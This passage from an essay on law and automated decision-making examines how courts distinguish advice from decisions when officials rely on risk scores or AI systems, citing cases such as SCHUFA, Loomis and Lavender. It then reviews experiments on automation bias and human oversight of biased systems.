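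On 16 August 2020, the data protection authority banned the system from 1 January 2021, when its use was due to become compulsory, unless the service had a suitable legal basis by then. The authority thought that existing law did not authorise this kind of profiling clearly enough and that the system breached Article 22. It accepted that internal guidelines left the final decision to advisers, but it considered those guidelines neither binding on the service nor open to outside review, and it could not rule out that some advisers would rely on the score alone.

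The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban on 18 December 2020. In its view Article 22 covered only decisions made without any human intervention, and the advisers intervened. It accepted these safeguards as sufficient:

- A guideline, which the court considered binding throughout the service, told advisers to discuss the calculated chances with the job-seeker.
- Advisers had to record it if the job-seeker disagreed with the assessment.
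- Advisers, not the system, made the final assessment.
- The service had issued working instructions and held training so that advisers would not adopt the result unquestioned.

All of these concern what advisers ought to do. The authority had argued that, in practice, shorter appointments would lead advisers to adopt the score routinely. The court set this argument aside, holding that it had to decide only whether the processing was lawful, which was a separate question from whether the service prevented misuse. Use of the system would not become compulsory for another two weeks, so the court could hardly have examined how advisers behaved in normal operation. But it could have asked how much time they would have for each person.

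The required records also don't show how often advisers override the system, because advisers have to keep them only when a job-seeker disagrees with the adviser. An adviser could accept every score for a year and still produce a full set of records.

The authority appealed to Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), which waited for the SCHUFA judgment and ruled two weeks later, on 21 December 2023. It agreed with the employment service that the law gave a sufficient basis for processing job-seekers' data in general, but it annulled the lower court's ruling on Article 22.

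The judges reasoned that the advisers' final say did not settle whether the decision was automated, because the lender in the SCHUFA case had the final say too. A human decision may be only formally separate from the calculation that shapes it. The judges accepted that the instructions and training might show that advisers did not sort people exclusively by the score. But the score could still be decisive, in which case the score itself would be the automated decision.

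The Verwaltungsgerichtshof could not say whether it was, because the lower court had made no findings on how advisers would use the system, including which other factors they would consider and how much weight they would give them. It sent the case back and told the lower court to hold an oral hearing. It also remarked that the statute governing the employment service plainly contained no provision that would permit the system if Article 22 applied.

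The ruling goes further than SCHUFA, because here one agency both calculates the score and uses it. Part of the circumvention argument was that a bank can't explain another company's score, a problem that need not arise within a single agency. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof did not discuss this difference. The extension still seems right, because the other part of the argument applies in both settings. An agency could otherwise escape the rules by having an employee confirm each result.

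On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled for the second time that the advisers still made the decisions. This is consistent with the higher court's ruling, which had left the facts open. How convincing such a finding is depends on the evidence for it. Guidelines and training can show what an agency wants from its staff, but they are weak evidence of what staff do after a full day of appointments.

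Evidence of how advisers behave would include how long the conversations last and how often advisers move somebody to a different group. Advisers can learn about a person's debts, housing or motivation, which the system does not use, so one would expect them to override it at least occasionally, although a low override rate alone would not prove that they simply obey it. A test on closed files with randomly assigned scores would come much closer to answering the question the Verwaltungsgerichtshof asked than any training manual could.

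### Human review at Uber and Ola

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a different approach in April 2023, eight months before SCHUFA. Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola had sued for information about how the companies' systems managed them. Uber had blocked several drivers' accounts over suspected fraud, so they could no longer get work through the app. The company replied that its software only produced signals, which a specialist team of employees investigated before making the decisions.

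A lower court had accepted this account in 2021, but the Court of Appeal did not. It held that human intervention must be much more than a purely symbolic act, and that Uber had not shown that its employees' involvement met this standard. It therefore treated the blocking of accounts as automated decision-making and ordered Uber to explain it. In the Ola case, it ordered similar disclosure, including about the scores that estimated how likely a driver was to commit fraud.

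The standard is based on guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities. The guidelines require more than a token review. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

The Amsterdam judges examined what the human reviewer did, whereas the Court of Justice later examined what the software did and how it affected the outcome. These approaches can lead to different conclusions. If a reviewer studies each file for an hour and always ends up agreeing with the software, the review is more than a symbolic act, but the software's output may still be decisive. A reviewer who reverses one case in five at random adds no judgment, even though the outcome then matches the software's output in only four cases out of five, rather than in almost all.

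The burden of proof mattered as much as the legal standard. Unlike the drivers, Uber knew who had reviewed their cases and what those employees had looked at. The court expected Uber to show that the employees had really intervened, so gaps in the company's account counted against it. The drivers would probably have lost if they had been required to prove that the review was only a formality.

### A risk score in a Wisconsin courtroom

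*State v. Loomis* (2016) involved a judge who might have deferred to a machine when sentencing Eric Loomis. Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing from a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent, both charges connected with a drive-by shooting. The report prepared for sentencing included results from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, which rated him as high risk. The trial judge mentioned this assessment when ruling out probation, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record under earlier supervision. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

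Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal procedure. The company behind COMPAS kept its method secret, so he could not check how it had reached the scores. The tool also compared him with groups of offenders instead of assessing him as an individual, and it considered gender.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It allowed judges to consider a COMPAS score but forbade them to use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The score also must not be the "determinative" factor in deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. Judges must name other factors that independently support the sentence, and the reports they receive must carry written warnings about the tool's limits. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately to stress that a court may consider COMPAS but may not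 rely on it.

It is very hard to tell whether a judge relied on a score or only considered it. The Wisconsin justices' main evidence was the trial judge's own statement, made after the sentencing, that the score had only supported the other findings and that Loomis would have received the same sentence without it.

The explanation may well be true, since the other factors were serious enough that many judges would have ruled out probation on them alone. But the trial judge saw the score before passing sentence and could not know what the sentence would have been without it. People can be sincerely wrong about what influenced them. The duty to name independent factors doesn't show whether the score affected the sentence, because most criminal files contain enough material to justify more than one sentence. A judge who started from the score could find supporting reasons afterwards and write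 the same opinion as one who didn't.

### How the tests compare

The courts differed in what they asked and in what they accepted as an answer.

| Court | Question | Main proof | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albania's Constitutional Court | Is there an office-holder to review? | The decrees and Diella's legal status | Challenge rejected |
| Court of Justice of the European Union | Does the lender draw strongly on the score? | Finding that low scores almost always led to refusal | The score is a decision |
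| Austria's Federal Administrative Court (2020) | Do the advisers have the last word? | Guidelines, instructions and training | Ban lifted |
| Verwaltungsgerichtshof | Is the score decisive for the grouping? | Too few findings on actual use | Sent back |
| Amsterdam Court of Appeal | Is the human step more than symbolic? | Uber's account of its own review | Blocking was automated |
| Wisconsin Supreme Court | Was the score determinative? | The trial judge's explanation | Sentence upheld |

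The differences matter for an official who defers for good reasons, like the one in the earlier example, whose system is right more often than she is. She reads every file carefully and forms a view on each, but always adopts the system's answer because she can't tell which of its answers are wrong.

She would satisfy the Albanian approach, since she holds the office. She would probably also pass the Amsterdam test, because she has the power and competence to decide otherwise and studies each file. A court that followed *Loomis* would want independent reasons. She could honestly give them in the files where she agrees with the system, but where she disagreed and followed it anyway, her only honest reason would be that it is usually right.

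Under SCHUFA, the system's output would itself count as a decision if it significantly affected the people concerned, because the official follows it in every case. This would be true however accurate her decisions were. SCHUFA is therefore the ruling that best fits a rule meant to keep effective authority with people. It is poorly suited to a rule meant only to reduce mistakes, because it would restrict a practice that makes her decisions more accurate.

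Courts can therefore distinguish advice from a decision, and the Court of Justice and the Verwaltungsgerichtshof have shown that a human signature does not necessarily settle which one a machine's output is. Proving which it was is harder, and none of the rulings in the table rests on a comparison of what people decided with and without the machine's output. Without that comparison, the result may depend on who has to prove what. Uber lost because it could not show that its reviewers did enough, while in Wisconsin the trial judge's own statement was enough to uphold the sentence.

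## How law treats human advisers who decide in practice

Courts have often had to decide when a human adviser had taken over someone else's decision. They have seldom tried to find out what the official was thinking. Some judges looked at the consequences of refusing the advice, while others looked at the reasons the official gave or at how regularly people did what the adviser wanted.

### Advice that is costly to refuse

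US law requires a federal agency to consult wildlife officials before it does anything that might harm an endangered species. ELR's *Bennett v. Spear* summarizes a 1997 Supreme Court case in which the agency was the Bureau of Reclamation, which runs irrigation projects. The Fish and Wildlife Service sent the Bureau a "biological opinion" recommending that it keep its reservoirs above a minimum level to protect fish.

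Two ranchers and two irrigation districts who wanted that water sued the Service. The government replied that they had sued the wrong agency, because the Service had only advised the Bureau, which made the decision.

The Supreme Court let the case go ahead. The Bureau could legally reject the opinion, but it would have had to explain why, and its staff would have risked penalties if protected fish then died. Following the opinion protected them from those penalties. The Court concluded that advice with such consequences nearly determines what the other agency does, so people harmed by the outcome can challenge the advice itself. Cain writes in the law journal *Environs* that the Court had never before let anyone with a purely economic interest challenge a biological opinion directly.

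The proof that the Service decided in practice came mainly from the statute, which made it risky for the Bureau to refuse the Service's advice. Nobody had to count how often the Bureau followed it. In two earlier cases, on the census and on closing military bases, the Court had declined to review reports to the President, who could depart from them without that risk.

*Bennett* would therefore not cover an official who voluntarily consults a chatbot and always does what it recommends, since the official can refuse without penalty. A court that instead asked, as in the SCHUFA case, whether the official "draws strongly" on the chatbot's output might well call that output a decision.

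*Bennett* becomes more relevant if the agency requires officials to justify every override in writing and disciplines them for overrides that go badly but never for following the system. Those officials are in nearly the same position as the Bureau's staff, though a court might treat them differently because the pressure comes from an internal rule rather than an Act of Congress.

### A minister who let a colleague answer

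H. Lavender and Son wanted to extract gravel from good farmland in England. The local authority refused permission, and the company appealed to the Minister of Housing and Local Government, who had the legal power to decide. The Minister dismissed the appeal. He explained in his decision letter that his policy was to refuse such applications unless the Minister of Agriculture was content, and that the Minister of Agriculture still objected.

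In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), the High Court cancelled the minister's refusal of planning permission. Mr Justice Willis accepted that courts should not interfere with a minister's planning policies, but held that a policy may not dictate how the minister uses his discretion. The Minister of Housing had kept formal authority over the appeal, but his policy effectively left the decision to the Minister of Agriculture, who had no power over planning appeals, and the court found that unlawful.

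By the same reasoning, an official who refuses a licence only because a system rated the applicant as high risk has not decided the case. The court cancels the decision and the official has to make it again. This remedy would work equally well whether the adviser is a minister or a machine, because it doesn't require anything of the adviser.

Proof would be much harder to get. The company won because the Minister admitted in his letter what had happened. If he had written that he had weighed the farming objection against the need for gravel and found the objection stronger, the court would have had little evidence against him. An official today could ask a language model to write such a letter.

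Agencies can also lawfully adopt someone else's judgment in some circumstances. The Audit Commission, which rated English councils, had a rule that a very poor rating from the social care inspectorate lowered a council's overall category. Ealing council in London objected. vLex's *Lavender (H.) & Son Ltd v Minister of Housing and Local Government* records that a High Court judge referred to *Lavender* in considering the complaint and ruled for the council. The Court of Appeal reversed the ruling in 2005, holding that the Commission could properly use the assessment of a body with the appropriate skills.

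A government could defend its use of an AI system in a similar way, by arguing that it had tested the system, found it more accurate than its staff and chosen as a matter of policy to follow it. This argument seems fairly strong for something like a rating scheme, where the agency is free to choose its method. It is much weaker where a statute requires an official to consider each case on its merits, as Parliament required of the Minister of Housing.

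### Directors outside the boardroom

British company law holds the adviser responsible. Walker Morris' *Directors' duties* explains that section 251 of the Companies Act 2006 defines a "shadow director" as a person whose directions or instructions the company's directors are accustomed to follow. Witney, a company law researcher, traces the definition to an Act of 1917. Without this definition, someone could run a company through obedient directors and escape the duties and penalties that apply to directors.

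In the leading case, *Secretary of State for Trade and Industry v Deverell* (2000), the government tried to disqualify two men from running companies after a travel firm failed. According to Vistra's *The Deverell case*, the trial judge required proof that the board had taken a "subservient role" and exercised no substantial judgement of its own.

The Court of Appeal found this too strict. Lord Justice Morritt held that the purpose of the law is to identify people with "real influence" over a company's affairs, though not necessarily over all of them. The parties' own label for the arrangement isn't decisive. Advice can count as a direction, because both are forms of guidance. It is usually enough to prove what the person communicated and what the board then did. If the directors usually took the person's advice, it doesn't matter that they used their own judgement when they received none.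 It also doesn't matter whether they followed the advice mechanically or after thinking it over.

Morritt's test is about who controls the outcome, so it applies even when deferring is wise. Directors who read every recommendation, consider it carefully and nearly always adopt it would meet the test, and so would the careful official whose AI system is right more often than she is.

Morritt's standard of proof has the same weakness as an agreement rate, since a board that follows advice may have done the same without it. In a disqualification case, a judge can look at a few important decisions and ask whether the directors would have made them alone, but this is hardly possible with 50,000 benefit claims.

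The law also exempts advice that people give in a professional capacity, so a tax lawyer does not become a director even if the board always follows their advice on tax. The exemption seems sensible because professionals advise within one field, and their clients can sue them for negligence or report them to a regulator.

A vendor might argue that its AI system is just another professional adviser. That argument is more plausible for a tool that only appraises property than for one that comments on every item on a board's agenda. Lawfare makes a related point about government. Contractors have usually worked within fairly well-defined limits, but agencies buy AI systems to provide "intelligence" in general, which encourages the agencies to delegate more and more.

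### Contractors who may advise but not decide

The United States has management rules on the same problem. The Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998, or FAIR Act, defines an "inherently governmental function" as one so closely tied to the public interest that federal employees must perform it. *Policy Letter 11-01, Performance of Inherently Governmental and Critical Functions* (2011), from the White House's Office of Federal Procurement Policy, explains how to apply the definition to contractors.

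Under the letter, work is inherently governmental if it involves exercising sovereign power, such as arresting people or sentencing them to prison, or using discretion that commits the government to one course of action when others are available. The letter's examples include combat, setting agency policy and awarding contracts. A contractor may still exercise some discretion if existing rules set the range of acceptable decisions and officials oversee the results, giving final approval where necessary.

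The law normally allows advice. When a federal agency chooses a supplier, for instance, a contractor may write the technical evaluation, draft the price memorandum and sit on the evaluation board without a vote, but federal employees must vote, decide whether the price is reasonable and award the contract.

The letter nevertheless limits how far advice can go. A contractor may not be so heavily involved, or deliver a product so close to the final one, as to "effectively preempt" the officials' decision. The Office explained that approval must not be a "rubber stamp", meaning that the government depends completely on the contractor's superior knowledge and can't evaluate the draft independently or consider alternatives. Agencies must also ask whether time pressure restricts the officials' power of final approval. An official with 40 files and time to check only nine would fail this standard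 on the other 31.

The Office gave agencies a long list of duties to prevent this:

- Before awarding a contract, they must record why the work is not inherently governmental and confirm that they can manage the contractor.
- They must assign enough qualified employees to judge the work independently for as long as the contract lasts.
- The contract must set the range of acceptable decisions.
- Officials must look more closely at advice and recommendations that could influence their own decisions, and the final action must reflect their independent conclusions.
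- If a contractor has taken over reserved work, the agency must strengthen its oversight or bring the work back in-house.

Most of these duties would need little change to cover AI systems, and some agencies already use the same language for AI. Burr & Forman's *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?* quotes a tender notice in which the government promises to keep "sole responsibility for all inherently governmental functions" and not to delegate decision-making authority to any AI tool.

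Nobody outside the government can enforce the letter, which is its main defect. Section 6 bars anyone from using it to challenge what an agency does or fails to do. Compliance therefore depends on the agencies and on auditors, chiefly the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress.

GAO auditors found that contractors often do work close to what is reserved for government employees. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 110-530* discussed a GAO review of 117 work descriptions for service contracts at the Department of Homeland Security, more than half of which involved services that closely support inherently governmental functions. ClearanceJobs' *GAO latest to criticize government services contracts* (2012) reported a similar result for 230 contracts in a later review of five agencies. Neither figure shows a breach, because contractors may do such work under proper supervision.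 In the earlier review, GAO drew no conclusion about whether any contractor had improperly done the government's work.

GAO's *DHS Service Contracts* (2020), which examined eight Homeland Security contracts that needed extra attention, suggests that supervision was poor. On six of them, officials could not name anything they did to stop the contractor from taking over government functions. They checked whether the contractor's work was good and on time, which doesn't show who is actually making the decisions. Officials in one part of the department said they had relied on the contractor to report whether it was doing work outside its contract.

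The department also planned poorly for supervision. None of the nine forms GAO reviewed for contracts involving work close to what only federal employees may do estimated how many federal employees would be needed to supervise it. Eight contracts are too few to represent the whole department, but GAO chose them because they carried the risk the rules were written to address.

GAO did approve of one safeguard. On a contract for answering public records requests, the software let only users with federal credentials approve a response. This reliably keeps contractors from approving anything. But an employee could still approve every draft without reading it, so the safeguard protects formal authority without changing who has effective authority.

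A related rule in federal procurement is easier to enforce, because companies that lose a contract can go to court. Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, explains the rule in *Abdicated Judgment*. The official who chooses a supplier may use other people's analyses, but the choice must represent the official's "independent judgment" and the file must give the reasons. Courts have held that repeating the evaluators' findings is not enough. Tillipman warns that AI can fill a file with ratings and polished comparisons that nobody in the agency can defend.

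### The bar on questioning officials

Questioning an official under oath is an obvious way to prove that the official merely copied advice, but American courts rarely allow it because of the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Morgan* (1941).

The dispute began when the Secretary of Agriculture capped the fees that livestock-selling firms could charge at the Kansas City stockyards. The firms complained that the Secretary had signed the order without hearing or reading the evidence and had relied on what his staff told him. When the case first reached the Supreme Court, in 1936, the Court ruled that staff could sift and summarise the evidence, but the person who decided had to consider it.

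By 1941 the case was before the Court for the fourth time. The firms had questioned the Secretary at trial about how much of the record he had studied and what he had discussed with his subordinates. The Court held that the trial judges should not have allowed this. Justice Felix Frankfurter compared the Secretary to a judge, whose independence would not survive such questioning. A federal appeals court quoted the passage in 1991, in a ruling published by Justia.

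These two rulings fit together badly. An official must personally consider the evidence, but a person who suspects otherwise normally can't ask.

The Supreme Court allowed an exception in *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971). Courts may look beyond the official file, and even question decision-makers, after a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior" (quoted in Gavoor and Platt, 2020). Every federal appeals court recognises this exception, but according to National Law Review's *Going Beyond*, the overwhelming majority of courts asked to use it have declined.

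The best-known success concerned the 2020 census. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had added a citizenship question and said the Justice Department wanted the data to enforce voting rights law. The evidence showed that Ross's department had gone to great lengths to get another agency to ask for the data. The Supreme Court found that the stated reason "seems to have been contrived" (*Dept. of Commerce v. New York*, 2019, reproduced by LexisNexis).

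Even there, Ross never had to testify. The trial court ordered him to, but the Supreme Court blocked the order in 2018. A separate opinion in Counsel Stack's *In Re Department of Commerce* called the plan to examine Ross's thinking "highly unusual". The challengers won with documents and other officials' testimony.

An official who kept asking a chatbot the same question until it gave the desired answer, and then cited its advice, would be acting rather like Ross's department. But the exception fits ordinary deference poorly. An official who signs what the system recommends because it is usually right has not acted in bad faith, and a court might not call the conduct improper either.

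Challengers can sometimes attack the advice instead of having to show what the official was thinking. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, cites a federal appeals court's warning that officials who rely on "severely skewed staff summaries" of public comments may be breaking their duty to consider those comments. A judge can test this by comparing the summary with the comments, and it would make little difference whether an employee or a language model wrote the summary.

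### When the adviser is a machine

The shadow director rules work partly by deterrence. A court can ban a shadow director from running companies for up to 15 years, and that risk may make people more careful about telling a board what to do. Software has no career or savings to lose. Its vendor has money to lose, but would reply that it never knew what the board had asked and gave no instructions about that company. The official who followed the advice may then be the only person who can be held responsible.

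Human advisers can also answer questions about their reasoning, but Tillipman points out that a commercial licence may prevent the agency from examining how an AI tool assessed a proposal. A chatbot will give reasons if asked, though they may not be what produced its answer.

A machine's advice, however, can leave much better evidence than a conversation between two ministers. If the agency logs every recommendation, a court can see what the system proposed, when the official signed and how much of the text the official changed. For every decision the office made, the court would then have evidence of the communication and its consequence, which Morritt thought sufficient in most cases.

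An auditor can also give a saved copy of the AI system the original file with one fact changed and see whether its recommendation changes. Nobody could have tested the Minister of Agriculture this way to find out whether he would have objected to the gravel pit on poorer soil, because by the time of the trial he knew about the lawsuit. A saved copy of the system is not affected by later events. The test shows what drove the recommendation, but not how the official would have responded to a different one. To learn that, the auditor needs to test officials as well.

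*Morgan* should be less of an obstacle to seeing a machine's output than to questioning an official, because Frankfurter wanted to protect the independence of people who make decisions, and software has none. The official's prompts are a harder case. A prompt like "find me a reason to refuse this claim" reveals a good deal about the official's thinking, and the agency would probably argue that it deserves the same protection as a private note to a colleague.

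*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) proposes making part of this evidence compulsory. For each AI system used in an action, an agency would have to add a dossier to the official file covering the system's purpose, how the agency tested and monitored it, and which version was running. Courts would defer more to agencies that had audited their systems properly. An auditor rerunning the system would need to know the version because vendors regularly update and withdraw models. Even with the right version, the same prompt may produce different answers, so the auditor would have to repeat each test many times.

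A dossier covers only the systems an agency knows about. In early 2026, a company that had lost a federal contract alleged that the agency had relied on generative AI in place of its human evaluators, but the company dropped the argument for lack of evidence, according to Washington Technology's *Disclosure for thee but not for me* (2026). If evaluators paste proposals into a chatbot their agency has not approved, the agency has no log to hand over and cannot know which model to rerun.

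## Experiments on scores and recommendations

A court deciding whether an official judged a case or merely copied a system's output has to work from files and testimony. Researchers can study this more easily because they control the advice. They can make it wrong on purpose, attribute it to a person or a machine, or withhold it from some participants, and then count how many decisions change. People sided with a machine against contrary evidence about two-thirds of the time in one well-known experiment and about a tenth of the time in another. Much of that gap probably comes from how the researchers set up the tasks.

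### Students at a flight simulator

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who monitored a simulated flight with and without a computer's help. The participants were students, though later papers sometimes describe them as flight crews. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, evidently covers the same experiment and lists 80 undergraduates who took part as a course requirement.

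Each student flew eight simulated flights, each lasting just over eight minutes. They had to keep a marker on a moving target with a joystick, and to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on the map. There were 100 of these events in all. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

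The aid failed in 12 of the 100 events. In six, it gave no alert, and a student who missed the event as a result made an omission error. A caseworker would make the same kind of error by missing a forged payslip because the software had not flagged the file. In the other six, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted, and a student who followed it made a commission error. Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3 percent for students without it. Those with the aid also followed 65 percent of its wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

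On average, the students thought the aid gave correct instructions about 82 percent of the time, when the true figure was 94 percent. Students who thought it erred more often made fewer commission errors, and those who felt it relieved them of responsibility made more errors of both kinds. These are correlations among 39 people, so they don't prove what caused the errors.

Skitka reports that students with the aid averaged about 89 correct responses over all 100 events, and those without it about 84. According to the abstract of the 1999 article, students without the aid outperformed those who had it, but this is true only of the 12 events that the aid got wrong. The totals imply that the aid led to about 11 more correct responses in the 88 events where it worked and about six fewer in the other 12. Justified reliance and automation bias therefore occurred together, and taking the aid away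 would have increased the total number of mistakes.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes separate trials with real pilots, which may be the source of the confusion about flight crews. During a simulated flight, the alert system falsely indicated an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine, although the researchers had reminded them of five other indicators they could check. Afterwards, the same pilots said the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

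The article doesn't say how many pilots took part, but the experiment suggests that professional training does not prevent commission errors. The pilots knew the right procedure and could describe it, but they did not follow it. This is also a reason to be careful with officials' accounts of their own decisions, such as the trial judge's assurance in *Loomis* that the risk score had made no difference to the sentence.

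### A score for three teachers

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) tested a decision much closer to public administration. Participants acted as board members of a Dutch high school, a role that ordinary Dutch citizens can hold. The school had hired three teachers for a trial period and could keep only two.

For each teacher, participants saw a short written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. The researchers told half the participants that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the score, and the other half that consultants had. Both groups read that the score was 95 percent accurate.

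The teacher with the lowest score, a 4, never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to choose whether to believe the score or the evaluation. The table shows how many followed the score by dropping her.

| Study | Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| March 2020 | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
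| February 2021 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Most participants in every group dropped the teacher with the worst evaluation instead. In the first two studies, the differences between the algorithm and the consultants were small enough to be due to chance. In the third, civil servants were clearly less willing to follow the algorithm.

The third study took place a few weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made civil servants wary of algorithms, and one result gives this some support. Among the 498 civil servants who had not known that public bodies use algorithms, 6.9 percent followed the algorithm and 8.8 percent followed the consultants, a difference that could be due to chance. But a real difference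 is harder to detect in a smaller group.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc defined automation bias as following an algorithm more readily than a human expert who gives the same advice, and they found none. But every participant saw a score, so these percentages, like any agreement rate, don't show how many would have made the same decision without one. If 2 percent would have dropped the same teacher without a score, the score changed about one decision in ten, and if 11 percent would have, it changed almost none. The results are therefore evidence that participants did not trust the algorithm more than a human expert, but not that they decided independently of the advice.

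Comparing the lowest-scoring teacher with the third teacher, who had neither the lowest score nor the worst evaluation, gives a rough estimate of the low score's effect. In the first study, the researchers randomly varied which of these two had the better evaluation, so their evaluations should have been about equally good on average. About 12 percent of all participants dropped the lowest-scoring teacher and 9 percent dropped the third, so the low score seems to have had only a small effect on the choice between them. This doesn't tell us how many participants would have chosen differently without any scores.

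It is also unclear whether participants were right to ignore the score. The task had no correct answer, and a score that really was 95 percent accurate might well be better evidence than a brief comment from a personnel officer. Participants who seemed to show healthy independence could have been failing to use good advice.

### Advice that fits a stereotype

An official might resist a system in general but follow it when it confirms a prejudice. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence, and tested for it in their second study by varying the surname of the lowest-scoring teacher. Some participants saw a typical Dutch surname, and others saw El Amrani, a common surname among Dutch people of Moroccan descent.

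Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 8.6 percent dropped her when she had a Dutch name and 12.3 percent when she was called El Amrani. The evidence for a real difference is fairly weak. If the name had no effect, a gap at least this large would still arise by chance about 8 percent of the time, or 4 percent counting only gaps in the direction the researchers predicted.

Most of the difference came from participants who thought that consultants had produced the score. In that group, 6.2 percent dropped the teacher with the Dutch name and 12.9 percent dropped El Amrani. Among participants who thought that an algorithm had produced it, the figures were 10.6 and 11.6 percent. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc concluded that people selectively follow both kinds of advice, because the contrast between the two groups could be due to chance. That reading is defensible, but a gap of one percentage point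 is very little evidence that people selectively follow an algorithm.

The design also can't separate selective adherence from ordinary discrimination, because El Amrani always had the lowest score. Some participants may have been readier to drop her whatever her score was. To test this, the researchers would have needed a version in which she had a high score.

Civil servants in the third study did the opposite. They dropped El Amrani in 5.0 percent of cases and the teacher with the Dutch name in 8.3 percent. The scandal had involved discrimination against families with foreign backgrounds, which may have made the civil servants more alert to such discrimination. They may also have wanted to give a respectable answer, since a panel linked to the government had invited them.

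### A biased system and its human overseers

Researchers at the European Commission ran an experiment that did include people who decided without advice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany who worked in human resources or banking. The participants knew the kind of decision involved, though they were not officials, and 55 percent often used decision-support software at work.

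The researchers first had 528 members of the public act as applicants. Each did as many sums as possible in five minutes, then received money from a lender and decided how much to pay back. The professionals later saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. Those in human resources earned more if the person they chose had done more sums, and those in banking earned more if the person had repaid more.

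About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "generic" AI system whose inputs included gender and nationality. This system strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The rest saw grades from a "fair" system that left out both characteristics. The researchers told participants which kind of system they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

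In tests on the applicants' data, the generic system classified about 91 or 92 percent of applicants correctly and the fair one about 85 percent. The real figures may be lower, because the researchers did not set aside any applicants for a final test. Even so, most professionals would have earned significantly more by always following either system.

Even when a system gave one applicant a clearly better grade, participants chose that person only about 55 percent of the time, barely above the 50 percent expected by chance. They earned no more with AI than without it. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this result as algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a system's advice even when following it would lead to better decisions.

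But the advice still changed who got the jobs and loans. Professionals who decided alone favoured women somewhat. That preference disappeared when the fair system advised them and became a preference for men when the generic system did. The generic system also made participants less likely to choose Italians. Its human overseers adopted part of its bias instead of correcting it, and participants were equally likely to follow either system.

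A low agreement rate can hide a large effect on a group. Suppose women win 52 percent of contests against men when managers decide alone, and 48 percent when managers see a biased score. The score changes the net result in only 4 of 100 contests, and each manager could honestly say that she usually ignores it. Over 10,000 contests, however, men get 400 jobs that would otherwise have gone to women.

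The experiment gives little support to the idea that advice frees people to act on their prejudices. Participants had stated in advance what kind of applicant they preferred, and these preferences affected their choices about equally whether they had the fair system, the generic system or no system. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people followed the generic system more often when it favored the same kind of applicant they did. But their choices would match its recommendations more often even if they ignored it, because a manager who prefers men will often agree with a system that favors men.

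The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the experiment that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. That seems right for this kind of oversight, in which a person sees the grade before choosing and has no instructions on when to override it. Participants interviewed afterwards asked for such guidance.

### Friend or enemy aircraft

People have much less time to think about advice on military targets. In 2003, failures in a Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification helped cause two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, cite these accidents as one reason to study how people use such systems. They tested 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan.

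Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They looked at a partly hidden picture for seven or ten seconds and gave an answer. Usually, they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers attributed the recommendation to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. They also randomized whether the recommendation was right.

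Participants changed their first answer 23 percent of the time, which understates how often they gave way to the advice. If the advice was wrong in a random half of the rounds, it matched a participant's first answer about half the time, leaving no reason to switch. If all the switching happened when the advice disagreed with them, participants gave way in about 46 percent of disagreements. Some might have changed their minds anyway, but the experiment can't show how many, because participants couldn't revise their answers in the rounds without advice.

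Much of this switching may have been sensible, since someone who can't tell the aircraft apart loses little by trying the adviser's answer. In five practice rounds with unobstructed pictures and no time limit, participants got an average of 2.65 right, barely better than guessing. Those who got none right switched more than 25 percent of the time after AI advice, compared with 18 percent for those who got all five right.

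Horowitz and Kahn's main finding is that people with some knowledge and experience of AI switched their answers after its advice more often than people with the least or the most. After adjusting for other differences, they estimated that those with the least switched 20 percent of the time, those with somewhat more 25 percent, and those with the most 16 percent. They interpret this as overconfidence among people who have learned a little. The pattern might matter for a government that gives its staff a one-hour introduction to AI, but the differences are modest, and people who switched did not necessarily switch to a wrong answer.

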